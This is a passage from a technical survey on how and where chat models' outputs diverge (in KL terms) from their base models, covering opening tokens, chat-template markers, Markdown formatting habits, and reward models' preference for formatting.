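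*LightReasoner* (2025) measured how KL relates to top-token agreement between a stronger and a weaker model doing mathematics, not between a chat model and its base. The average KL was 1.99 nats where the two models' top tokens differed and 0.166 where they agreed, though a tenth of the positions with agreement exceeded 0.4. If both averages applied to the Llama-2 pair, the 22.3% of positions where the base model's first choice differed would account for 77% of the divergence. This is not an estimate for chat models, but it shows that a minority of positions can account for most of the divergence.

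The census alone doesn't determine how much of the total KL divergence comes from the 7.8% of positions that are shifted, because it is consistent with very different averages per position. If shifted positions average 3 nats and all others 0.02, the shifted positions account for 93% of the total. If they average 1 nat and the others 0.17, they account for 33%.

Lin and colleagues' statement that "alignment affects only a very small fraction of tokens" fairly describes token ranks, but it doesn't imply that the KL divergence is small or that style accounts for most of it.

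### How divergence changes along a response

Lin and colleagues also computed KL at each position and averaged it over the 1,000 answers. It fell as the answers went on. After about the fifth token, the chat model's choice had an average rank better than fifth in the base model, and by the end the base model's probability for it could be close to 1. (Since the answers were greedy, the curve is not an exact breakdown of the KL divergence, for the reason given in the previous section.)

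The decline also appears when neither model is a base model. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the SFT model from which that training started. Across 1,000 instructions, KL was high in the first tokens and then fell sharply. Both models could already hold a conversation, so learning to talk like an assistant at all can't be the whole reason that openings diverge.

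Qi and colleagues then had the DPO model write only the first part of each response and the SFT model write the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than blending the two models at every position. Early divergence seems to yield more reward per nat of KL, at least as measured by their reward model.

Reward models can also learn from the beginnings of responses. On one dataset, a reward model trained on whole responses scored 75.85% on a standard test. One trained on only the first 40% of each response scored 76.35%, and one trained on only the first quarter scored 69.92%. But 40% of a response can be several paragraphs, so these results are weaker evidence about the first few tokens than the KL curve is.

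*Sparse but Critical* reports that in models trained by RLVR directly from a base model, most token positions barely change. The average divergence is highest near the start, declines through the middle and rises modestly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. After SFT, the divergence is higher throughout and also peaks at the start. The study uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An opening word with a KL divergence of 5.89 nats would therefore count for at most 0.69, so the early peak would probably look steeper in KL.

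Ordinary chat models disagree with their base models less as the answer gets longer, and the rate of disagreement stays low. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, don't follow this pattern. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's greedy answers to mathematics and science problems and checked how often smaller models would have chosen a different token. The rate of disagreement between the reasoning model and a small base or chat model drops to about 0.2, then rises to about 0.3 and stays there.

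A small reasoning model trained on similar data agreed with the large one from the beginning, so the difference in size does not explain the rebound. Most of the disagreements come at the start of sentences, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the disagreement rate drops from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens. In ordinary chat models, disagreements with the base model are spread fairly evenly across the sentence.

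The first tokens of a response can have a high divergence per token without making up a large share of the total. Suppose the first 10 tokens average 2 nats each and the next 290 average 0.1. Then 59% of the divergence comes after the tenth token. The share from the first tokens is even smaller for reasoning models. If a chain of thought runs to 4,000 tokens with a disagreement rate of 0.3, the first 100 tokens account for at most 8% of the disagreements, even if the models disagree on every one of them.

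### Why openings diverge most

The usual explanation is that the opening words establish what kind of text the base model is continuing. Before the first word, the text could continue in many ways, such as with an answer, another question, a forum thread or a repetition of the prompt. Lin and colleagues report that once the context contains "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can fluently produce the answer by itself.

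In a simple model, the base model writes like an assistant with probability ε and otherwise writes something else, while the chat model always writes like that same assistant. The base model then gives every response at least ε times the probability that the chat model gives it, so the log ratio of the two probabilities is at most ln(1/ε), and so is the KL divergence. If ε is one in a thousand, the KL divergence over the whole response is at most 6.9 nats, whether the response has 20 tokens or 2,000. The divergence comes from the tokens that distinguish the assistant's writing from other text, and these tend to come early.

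Suppose an assistant opens half of its responses with "Thank", while other text opens that way one time in a thousand. If a text initially has a 0.1% probability of being an assistant's, seeing "Thank" raises that to 33%. If "you for asking!" comes next half the time in assistant text and 1% of the time in other text, seeing it raises the probability to 96%. From then on, the base model predicts almost as the assistant would, without any change to its weights.

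Real chat models don't behave exactly like a base model imitating an assistant. Some of their habits may be rarer in that imitation, and each such habit adds divergence every time it appears. The sentence openings of reasoning models seem to be an example. One "wait" does not make the next one certain, so the small model still can't fully predict later ones. Unlike a greeting, the opening is chosen afresh in every sentence, so it keeps adding to the divergence.

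*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) describes headings and lists as self-reinforcing, because each one makes more text of the same pattern likely. A base model should therefore give the second bullet in a list a much higher probability than the first. But the same study found no statistically significant effect of instruction tuning or RLHF on its measure of stylistic divergence (p > 0.25), and attributes the divergence to how models generate text. The null result may only mean that there were too few models or too much variation among them, but it is a reason not to attribute every stylistic habit of a chat model to chat training.

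The curve also falls because later tokens depend on earlier content, not just earlier style. Once an answer has named Jerry Siegel as a creator of Superman, both models can predict Joe Shuster, whatever the tone. Some early choices are substantive rather than stylistic. *Sparse but Critical* links the early peak in mathematical answers to high-level decisions about how to proceed.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how much can depend on the opening word. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "No" and added that the company was still called Facebook, Inc. The base model, prompted with a few examples, correctly answered "Yes" and named Meta. Once "No" is in the context, the false sentences that follow are natural continuations for either model. A count of shifted tokens could therefore find most of the answer unshifted, even though the two models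 give opposite answers when each generates its own. Agreement at later positions shows that the base model would continue the chat model's text in the same way, but not that it would have reached the same answer.

### Different training shifts different words

A chat model's divergence from its base combines the effects of several training stages, which do not all shift the same tokens. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' count of shifted tokens on models trained with synthetic reasoning problems. One version was trained by SFT on worked solutions, and the other by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for correct answers.

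| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Words such as "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm" were prominent among those that SFT shifted. After GRPO, the shifted words included "count", "sum" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT gives the model much of the surface style of its training text, while reinforcement learning makes a few targeted changes to how the model reasons.

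The amount of change clearly differs, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL is lower after reinforcement learning than after SFT. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found the same for models trained on mathematics, across several kinds of task. The difference in the kind of change is less certain because the evidence comes from word clouds, and "sum" could be part of a calculation or of a habitual way of phrasing one.

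The comparison has other limits. SFT used five times GRPO's learning rate and trained on solutions written by another model, while GRPO trained on the model's own outputs with a small KL penalty. More importantly, the "base" models in this census had already had instruction training. They already produced greetings and refusals, so the experiment was unlikely to show a change in how often these appear. The SFT row resembles the figures for Llama-2 and Vicuna, but it describes a different stage of training.

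Even the tiny shifts after GRPO can add up to a few nats. In one of the training runs, the smoothed KL from the starting model stayed below 0.004. If this is an average per token, as is usual in such logs, the total is at most about 5 nats over a response of 1,330 tokens, the average length at the end of the run. The single word "Certainly" contributed about as much in the earlier example.

### The missing total

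No published study appears to have totaled the KL divergence, in nats, between a chat model and its base for each class of token. The share from greetings, connectives, list markers or refusals is therefore unknown, even for the models in the original census.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closest in method. It compares a model before and after training and averages the KL separately over tokens in factual claims that a check supported and tokens in claims that it did not. But it sorts tokens by accuracy rather than style, and its averages have to be multiplied by the number of tokens in each class to get that class's contribution to the total KL.

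Calculating style's contribution would need only the next-token KLs and context labels described earlier. Totals under a strict and a generous definition of style would show how much the result depends on the labels. Lin and colleagues already had a KL value and a rank for every position in their 1,000 answers. Summing the KL values by rank would at least have shown how much of the KL in those greedy answers fell on the 7.8% of positions they called shifted.

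## Chat template tokens

The markers of a chat template are easy to identify because developers define them in advance, whereas deciding whether a word is stylistic takes judgment. A *chat template* is the fixed layout of special tokens and role names that marks who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The text starts with a marker for the beginning of the document. The user's turn then consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the message "Hi, how are you doing today?" and a closing marker. The model's turn follows the same layout, with the word "model" and the reply "I'm doing very well thanks!"

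Software supplies all the tokens before the reply. The chat model generates the reply and the closing marker after it, and only these generated tokens contribute terms to the KL divergence.

### Markers in the prompt

The divergence compares two distributions over responses to a given prompt. If x is the whole prompt, including the template markers, each sampled response y contributes ln [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)]. Neither model has to predict x, so template tokens before the response add no terms to the divergence.

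Template tokens do affect all the terms that follow, because every next-token distribution depends on x. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) measures effects of this kind by placing the same text in the user, system and assistant roles and computing the KL divergence between one model's next-token predictions under the different roles. The words and the weights are identical, so any divergence comes from the role markers. As a control, it changes one ordinary word in a sentence that introduces the text, for example by calling the text a hospital's record or a school's record.

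Some template tokens can be part of either the prompt or the model's output. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two language models, lists special tokens for reasoning and tool calls as well as for the assistant's turn. The tag that opens the reasoning adds its own term to the KL divergence if the model has to generate it, but not if software inserts it as part of the prompt.

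### The marker that ends the turn

Suppose a chat model has finished its answer and gives the closing marker a probability of 0.99, while the base model gives it one in a million. That position contributes

0.99 ln(0.99/0.000001) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.999999) = 13.67 − 0.05 = 13.62 nats.

The marker, which the user never sees, contributes more than twice as much KL as "Certainly" did in the earlier example. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of at least 2.2 million to produce as much.

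The base model might also have stopped at that point, but with its own end-of-document marker. If it does so half the time, and we count both markers as the same event, "stop", the position contributes 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64 nats. The other 13 nats came from the models using different markers. The remaining 0.64 nats reflect a difference in behavior, since a base model that doesn't stop may go on to write about the Gregorian calendar.

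Someone has to decide which markers count as equivalent. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents a method for combining models with different vocabularies. The method can match beginning-of-text and end-of-text markers automatically, but a person still has to specify the other matches.

An alternative is to delete all special tokens from both distributions and rescale what is left, as *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* does. This is mostly harmless in the middle of a message. At the end of an answer, it would compare what the two models write in the 1% of cases where the chat model carries on, and would give that comparison full weight. By the split by feature, it should get a weight of 0.01, with the divergence of the choice between stopping and continuing added separately. (The study avoids the problem by leaving out the last position of each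 message.)

Like Lin and colleagues' census, *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists a closing marker among the top shifted tokens, but it studies continued pretraining on medical text rather than ordinary chat training. It compares a base model before and after this training on questions from a general-knowledge exam. Updating all the model's weights shifted 5.61% of positions, and the paper's examples are the closing marker, "CIF", "Registered", "progression" and "median". The medical data included question-and-answer material, so the marker may have come from its formatting. The list compares ranks rather than nats, but it shows that a closing marker can move a long way in rank without any training on human preferences.

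### What the base model reads

The base model needs text to continue, and the choice of text is part of the definition of Q. The base model could receive the question in the chat template, on its own, or in a plain layout with labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:".

In an invented example, a chat model opens 90% of its responses with "Certainly". The base model might give that word a probability of 0.01% after a bare question, since another question could easily come next in a document. The probability might rise to 0.1% after a question-and-answer layout, and to 10% after a chat template that the base model saw in training. The first position would then contribute 7.96, 5.89 or 1.76 nats. All three would be correct KL divergences between the same two sets of weights, and they differ only because the base model was given different prompts.

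*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scores sets of responses with a base model and notes that the formatting of the context affects its results. One of its layouts gives the prompt once, followed by responses under headings such as "Response A:". The other repeats the prompt before each response. Both layouts let the base model pick up habits from earlier responses, which suits the study because it measures diversity. In a KL measurement, however, earlier responses would already supply some of the style whose contribution is being measured.

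The KL divergence between the two models, KL(P(· | x) || Q(· | x′)), is well defined even if they read different prompts x and x′, as long as both score the same response tokens. Comparisons of internal activity match the models position by position, so both models need to read the same tokens. For this reason, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compared base and chat models internally, left the template out rather than use it only for the chat model. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether this choice was principled, since some features specific to chat models may mostly respond to the control tokens.

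*LLM DNA* (2025) also favors leaving the template out for both models, concluding that this allows a fairer comparison with base models. It predicts which models are related from a fingerprint of each model's behavior, and removing the template from the chat models raised accuracy by 1–3%. Leaving the template out may well be right for tracing ancestry. But accuracy could have improved because a chat model resembles its base more closely without the template, in which case leaving it out would understate the divergence of the chat model as people use it.

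### Removing the template changes the chat model too

Evidence for that worry comes from Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, who studied how templates affect the variety of a chat model's output. They presented the same instructions in four ways:

- the full template, with the model's own markers;
- a fake template, which kept the layout but replaced the markers with meaningless ones;
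- a minimal dialogue, with only the plain words "user:" and "assistant:";
- the bare instruction.

They tested five chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on nine tasks. For the commonsense questions and story completions, each model wrote ten responses to each of 512 prompts, and they measured diversity as the average distance between the responses' embeddings. For news, travel and book recommendations, they measured it as the entropy of the topics, places or titles in 1,024 responses.

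The bare instruction gave more diverse output than the full template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, Llama's score doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Its entropy for book titles rose from 1.49 to 4.03. The paper defines this entropy as normalized, which would limit it to 1, so the published values are presumably ordinary entropies. In one example, random news stories written with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those written with the bare instruction also covered sports, health and politics.

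Changing the markers mattered less. The fake template improved diversity only modestly, and the minimal dialogue improved it more but still produced much less diversity than the bare instruction. The loss of diversity therefore seems to come largely from the dialogue layout, so even a plain "user:" and "assistant:" layout is not neutral, at least for a chat model.

These models are now old, but later work has found the same effect. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) prompted fourteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the prompt used a chat template, while answers without the template also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

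Diversity bears on KL because the divergence can be written as

KL(P||Q) = −H(P) − E [ln Q(y)],

where H(P) is the entropy of the chat model's responses and y is a response sampled from P. If a template lowers that entropy by 5 nats and the responses stay equally probable under the base model on average, the KL divergence rises by 5 nats. Yun and colleagues did find lower next-token entropy with templates, especially early in the response. They did not measure KL, and the narrower responses could also be likelier under the base model, which would offset some of the increase.

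Their retraining experiment is more direct evidence that a missing template brings back some of the base model's behavior. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of instructions, once with a chat template and once without. They then tested the templated version both with its template and with bare instructions. The benchmark scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained and tested with template | Trained with template, tested without | Trained and tested without template |
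|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| WSC273 (resolving pronouns) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 |

Without the template, the templated version scored closer to the base model on all six benchmarks, although the difference on MMLU is negligible. On GSM8K and IFEval, it lost all the gains from fine-tuning. The version that never had a template kept those gains, so the skills depend on the model receiving the format it was trained on rather than on special tokens as such. The similar scores are a good reason to run the chat model in its own format and to choose the base model's layout separately, although they don't prove that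 the output distributions are similar.

### When the base model never learned the markers

Giving both models the template looks like the cleanest comparison. It can go wrong if the base model never saw the markers in training.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes two models whose chat markers kept their random initial embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) throughout pretraining. The markers were first used in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and the main chat training. In the larger model, the mismatch between these random embeddings and those of ordinary tokens made training unstable. The developers fixed this by initializing each marker's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the word pieces that spell its name, then using a 100-step warmup.

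A base model from before that stage would receive meaningless vectors in its prompt, and some of the divergence would come from its reaction to that noise. The markers also cause problems in the output, because training on text that never contains a token pushes that token's probability down, but not toward any particular value. If the closing marker has a probability of one in a billion rather than one in a million, its position contributes 20.5 nats instead of 13.6, and the extra 6.8 nats reflect no observable difference in behavior.

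A base model may also have seen the template markers in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found untrained special tokens in many models, but some tokens that should have been untrained had apparently occurred in the training data, probably in code repositories and guides to language models. A base checkpoint taken after mid-training may have learned the template very well, which would probably make its divergence from the chat model smaller. The measured divergence can therefore differ considerably depending on which checkpoint is used as the base model.

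Minder and colleagues found that some template tokens in Llama models had embeddings very different from the rest. In their experiments on those models, they replaced the template tokens with ordinary ones, such as a double line break or a row of hash signs. Both the base and chat models can process this input, but it differs slightly from the chat model's usual format.

### What a KL figure has to specify

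A reported KL between a chat model and its base can't be interpreted or reproduced without:

- the exact checkpoints, including whether the base model had been through mid-training;
- the exact text that each model received, with markers, role names and any system prompt;
- the source of the responses, the sampling settings and the direction of the divergence;
- the treatment of special tokens in the output, which a researcher can keep, merge with their equivalents or remove;
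- the positions included, and whether the figure is a sum, a mean or a median.

*Features as Rewards* is a good example of how to choose the direction of the KL divergence. It puts whichever model generated the responses first, whether that is the model before training or the trained one. How the divergence is summarized across positions also matters. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* takes the median, which is reasonable for comparing roles. But a median is unaffected by whether one position contributes 1 nat or 13.6, so it would miss most of the effect of a closing marker or a stock opening.

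### Where the difference sits in Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues report one of the few published figures for the KL divergence between a base model and its chat version. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 2B respond to 512 user requests and compared its next-token predictions with the base model's. The average KL was 0.482 per token over full responses and 1.69 over the second to tenth tokens, three and a half times as high. They excluded the first token from the second figure for a reason explained below.

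If these values are in nats, as is usual, a 300-token response at the average rate would have a total divergence of about 145 nats. The nine early tokens would account for 15 nats, or roughly a tenth. Most of the total would therefore come from later tokens, even though divergence per token is highest near the start. The total is also far more than best-of-n sampling could reach in practice.

The main experiment looked for the source of the difference inside the models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to a middle layer, took its *activations* (the vectors it had computed for each token), and passed them to the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions of this hybrid were from those of the complete chat model, and how much closer they came when the researchers restored some of the chat model's own activations:

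| Chat-model information restored at the middle layer | KL per token, full response | KL per token, tokens 2–10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| All activations at template tokens | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| About 1,600 of the most chat-specific latents | 0.230 | about 0.52 |
| All latents | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

*Latents* are directions in the activations that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers found them with a *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary of these directions for both models.

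The unpatched baseline in the first row is 0.282, lower than the KL of 0.482 between the base and chat models, because the hybrid's upper layers come from the chat model and already bring its predictions closer to the chat model's. The right comparison for the 0.239 in the second row is therefore 0.282. Comparing it with 0.482 would suggest that template tokens account for half of the divergence over the full response.

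On the correct comparison, restoring the template tokens removed 52% of the hybrid's divergence in the early tokens but only 15% over full responses. The first response token had to be left out because the last token of the prompt belongs to the template, and restoring it gives the chat model's prediction for the first response token almost exactly. Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behavior is concentrated in the template tokens, while noting that a considerable difference remains. The evidence for this conclusion is much stronger for the opening of a response than for the rest of it.

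These percentages indicate where the chat model holds information that its later layers use. They are not shares of the KL divergence, because template tokens in the prompt contribute nothing to it. The crosscoder results are similar. Of the 134 latents it found that were essentially absent from the base model, about 40% were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there.

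The experiment covers one layer of one small model. A repeat gave qualitatively similar results, but it used about 700,000 tokens of conversations that the Gemma chat model had not written.

Although the markers are pure convention, the chat model can store meaningful information at them. The researchers identified chat-only latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user, missing information, the length of answer the user wants, and personal questions to the model. When they amplified a latent for harmful requests, the chat model answered a question about making cheese by saying that it could not provide instructions.

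## Markdown, lists and other formatting habits

Chat models often answer in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks make text bold, hash signs make headings and hyphens make bullets. A response can contain dozens of these symbols, but most add very little divergence because they can be predicted from the first few.

### The first bullet and the ones after it

Take a chat model that puts a list in 80% of its responses, while its base model does so in 10%. On its own, that choice contributes 1.36 nats, as in the earlier example. Once the first item is in the context, both models are continuing a list. Suppose the chat model now adds another item with a probability of 98% and the base model with a probability of 90%. Each such choice contributes only

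0.98 ln(0.98/0.9) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.1) = 0.05 nats.

Four of these choices add 0.21 nats to a response that has a list, or 0.16 nats averaged over all responses, since a fifth of the chat model's responses have no list. The decision to start a list accounts for about 89% of the divergence from lists, although it produces only one in five bullets.

The base model may assign low probability to the asterisks that open a bold phrase, but not to the ones that close it, because an open bold phrase has to be closed. If the first item in a list starts with a bold name and a colon, the second probably will too.

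A formatting habit can cause divergence on ordinary words as well as on Markdown symbols. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes a ChatGPT answer to a user who wants a substitute for Brie. The answer's first sentence invites the user to "consider the following options", and a numbered list of five cheeses follows. A base model would also expect a list after that sentence, so most of the divergence would fall on the words that announced the list, and a tally restricted to Markdown symbols would miss it.

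*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, by Rohan Mahapatra, treats headings and lists as self-reinforcing because they narrow down what comes next, whereas a semicolon hardly does and so doesn't lead to more semicolons. Mahapatra acknowledges that no experiment has tested this mechanism causally. *Sparse but Critical* provides some indirect support. It found that the tokens at positions RLVR barely changed were mostly numerals, operators and the structural parts of mathematical expressions. Once an expression has begun, its notation limits the likely next tokens for any model.

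### What classifiers learn from formatting

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize which language model had written a text. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, set aside 1,000 for testing, and fine-tuned a text-embedding model on the first 512 tokens of each remaining text. One classifier distinguished the outputs of the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8% accuracy.

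If both kinds of error are equally common, the classifier bound from earlier gives 0.936 × ln(0.968/0.032), or about 3.2 nats. The paper doesn't report the two error rates separately, and the bound depends on them. It is 2.7 nats if every error was a base text classified as chat, and 6.2 nats if only one base text in a thousand was misclassified.

This would be a lower bound on the average KL divergence between the two models if they had responded to the same prompts, but they probably didn't. In the paper's general procedure, instruct models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, while base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The paper mentions no exception for the Qwen test. The classifier may have done well partly by distinguishing answers to requests from continuations of web pages.

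The models were also sampled differently. The instruct models always took their most likely token, while the base models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty. Differences in sampling alone are hard to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classifiers told pairs of sampling methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, though none of those methods included a repetition penalty. The 3.2 nats therefore describe the gap between two collections of text. They don't establish how far the instruct model diverges from its base on a given prompt, or how much of that divergence comes from formatting.

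The formatting tests served another purpose, to distinguish chat models from one another and base models from one another. In one, Sun and colleagues kept only the bold and italic markers, headings, numbers, bullets and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column covers five commercial chat models, and the others cover the instruct and base versions of four open models.

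| What the classifier saw | Commercial chat models | Instruct models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, without special characters | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Markdown elements only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Markdown alone is enough to identify which instruct model wrote a text more than three quarters of the time. Base models also have formatting habits, but much weaker ones. They are identified correctly 38.5% of the time, which Sun and colleagues describe as close to chance but which is far too high to be luck with 1,000 test texts per model.

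Removing every special character, including Markdown, lowers the instruct classifier's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Formatting and wording carry much of the same information about which model wrote a text, so formatting looks important when it is the only evidence but adds little when the classifier also has the words. For the same reason, style's share of the KL divergence depends on whether it is counted before or after other features.

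The researchers also asked the instruct models to answer in plain text, without lists, bold or other markup. Accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, so most of the differences between these models remain without Markdown. Even this small drop may not be entirely due to formatting, because the instruction can also change the content. When asked the question about Brie with the plain-text instruction, ChatGPT named two cheeses in two sentences, where it had previously described five.

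### Where two Gemini versions disagree most

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for the individual positions where two models disagree most, rather than classifying whole texts. They compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on responses that one version wrote to real user requests. At every position, they used each version's 20 most likely tokens to estimate the KL divergence between the two versions, then divided it by the sum of the versions' entropies. At the positions with the highest scores, they sampled 20 short continuations from each version and had another language model describe the differences.

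The differences were mostly in formatting or minor wording. One version put an equation in double dollar signs where the other used single ones, and one introduced a set of suggested anniversary messages with a hash-sign heading where the other used a line of bold text.

Dividing by entropy was meant to exclude positions where both models are uncertain, but it also favors rigid conventions. If one model opens a section with a hash sign 99% of the time and with bold text otherwise, and the other does the reverse, the KL divergence is 4.50 nats and the score is 40. If the models instead differ in which of two methods they use to solve a problem, with one choosing the first method 90% of the time and the other 10%, the KL divergence is 1.76 nats and the score is 2.7. The heading has 2.6 times the divergence of the method but 15 times the score, so formatting could dominate the top of this ranking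 even if it contributed less than half of the total KL. The short continuations also make a change in layout easier to spot than a change in approach.

The result shows how much formatting can change between two releases of one product, but it isn't direct evidence about base models because both Gemini versions were chat models. Kempf and colleagues checked by hand that Markdown tables had increased from 0.7% to 13.9% in the newer version. If these are shares of responses, the twentyfold increase adds only 0.29 nats per response to the KL divergence.

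### Frequencies compared with human text

Mahapatra's null result, mentioned earlier, does come from comparing base and instruct models. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from the same 15 essay prompts, on topics such as remote work and gene editing. For each of 24 features, including headings, bullets, semicolons and phrases like "delve into", Mahapatra divided its frequency in a model's texts by its frequency in a large collection of human-written documents, then averaged the 24 ratios.

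The average rose from 8.1 to 104.6 between the base and instruct versions of OLMo 2 1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral 7B. It fell from 12.4 to 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. None of these changes was statistically significant, but a test that can't detect a thirteenfold increase is not sensitive enough to show that base and instruct models have the same style. (The Mistral pair isn't a true pair either, since the base model is version 0.3 and the instruct model version 0.2.)

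The averages also depend heavily on single features. In the OLMo instruct model, headings are 2,097 times as frequent as in the human documents and account for more than 80% of the average. The ratio is this high largely because headings were about 800 times rarer in the document collection used for OLMo than in the Pile, which was used for most of the other models. Against the Pile, the ratio would be about 2.6. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, more than half of the average comes from "delve into". The apparent decline after instruction training may therefore have little to do with formatting.

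Frequency ratios are a poor guide to KL even when the estimates are good. If a habit occurs a times per thousand tokens in one text and b times in the other, and each occurrence is independent of the rest, it contributes about

a ln(a/b) − a + b nats per thousand tokens.

Applied to three of the features, with the Pile as the comparison, the formula gives very different results from the ratios:

| Feature | Uses per thousand tokens, human text | Uses per thousand tokens, models | Ratio | Nats per thousand tokens |
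|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve into" (Llama 3.1 8B base) | 0.0006 | 0.107 | 178 | 0.45 |
| Colons (average ratio for 13 models) | 5.28 | 7.23 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| Semicolons (average ratio for 13 models) | 8.76 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 7.5 |

A 178-fold increase in a very rare phrase is worth little more than a 37% increase in colons. The near-disappearance of semicolons is worth far more than either, yet it barely moves an average of ratios. (Many of the Pile's semicolons are probably in program code, so the 7.5 nats would be much too high for a comparison with human essays.)

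The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Kempf and colleagues look for the sharpest disagreements between two chat models in the same context. Mahapatra compares how often features occur overall, and two models can use the same number of headings but put them in different places. Neither study measures how much of the KL divergence between a chat model and its base comes from formatting.

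### Dashes that survive a ban on Markdown

Some formatting habits may extend into ordinary prose. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that the frequent em dashes in AI-written text are a remnant of Markdown. Models learn from documents that use various kinds of dashes to separate sections. When a user forbids headings and bullets, models can still use the em dash because it is also normal punctuation.

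Freeburg had twelve chat models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown. The instruction eliminated Markdown from every model's essays except those of Claude Haiku 3.5, which kept a little. Its effect on em dashes varied much more. GPT-4.1 went from 10.6 per thousand words to 9.1, and DeepSeek V3 from 7.0 to 5.4, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used no em dashes in either condition. In a second experiment, which also explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per thousand words.

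Unlike bullets, em dashes can keep adding divergence throughout a response. The human essays in the study averaged 3.2 em dashes per thousand words. If a base model used them at that rate and each dash was independent of the others, GPT-4.1's unrestricted rate would contribute about 5 nats of divergence per thousand words. A base model would probably predict more dashes after several had appeared, which would reduce the figure.

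The link between em dashes and Markdown is plausible but far from established. Models that use more Markdown tend to use more em dashes (rank correlation of about 0.59 in the published rates), but raters who like polished, organized writing could have encouraged both. Others attribute the dashes to nineteenth-century books in the training data. Freeburg concedes that the Markdown theory is hard to falsify, because it explains high rates by training that amplified the tendency and low rates by training that suppressed it.

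In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version each wrote ten essays. The base model's essays contained 28 Markdown elements in total, and the instruct model's contained 5. This suggests that a chat model can also diverge from its base by formatting less, though ten essays per model are not much evidence, and a good writer would avoid bullets in an essay anyway.

### Reward models that favor formatting

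Where chat training does add formatting, one likely reason is that formatted answers score better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a given feature, removed it, and had several preference models choose between the two versions. The content was otherwise identical, so an unbiased model should pick each version about half the time. The table shows how often, in percent, each model preferred the version with the feature:

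| Preference model | Bold | List | Affirmative phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 21.0 |

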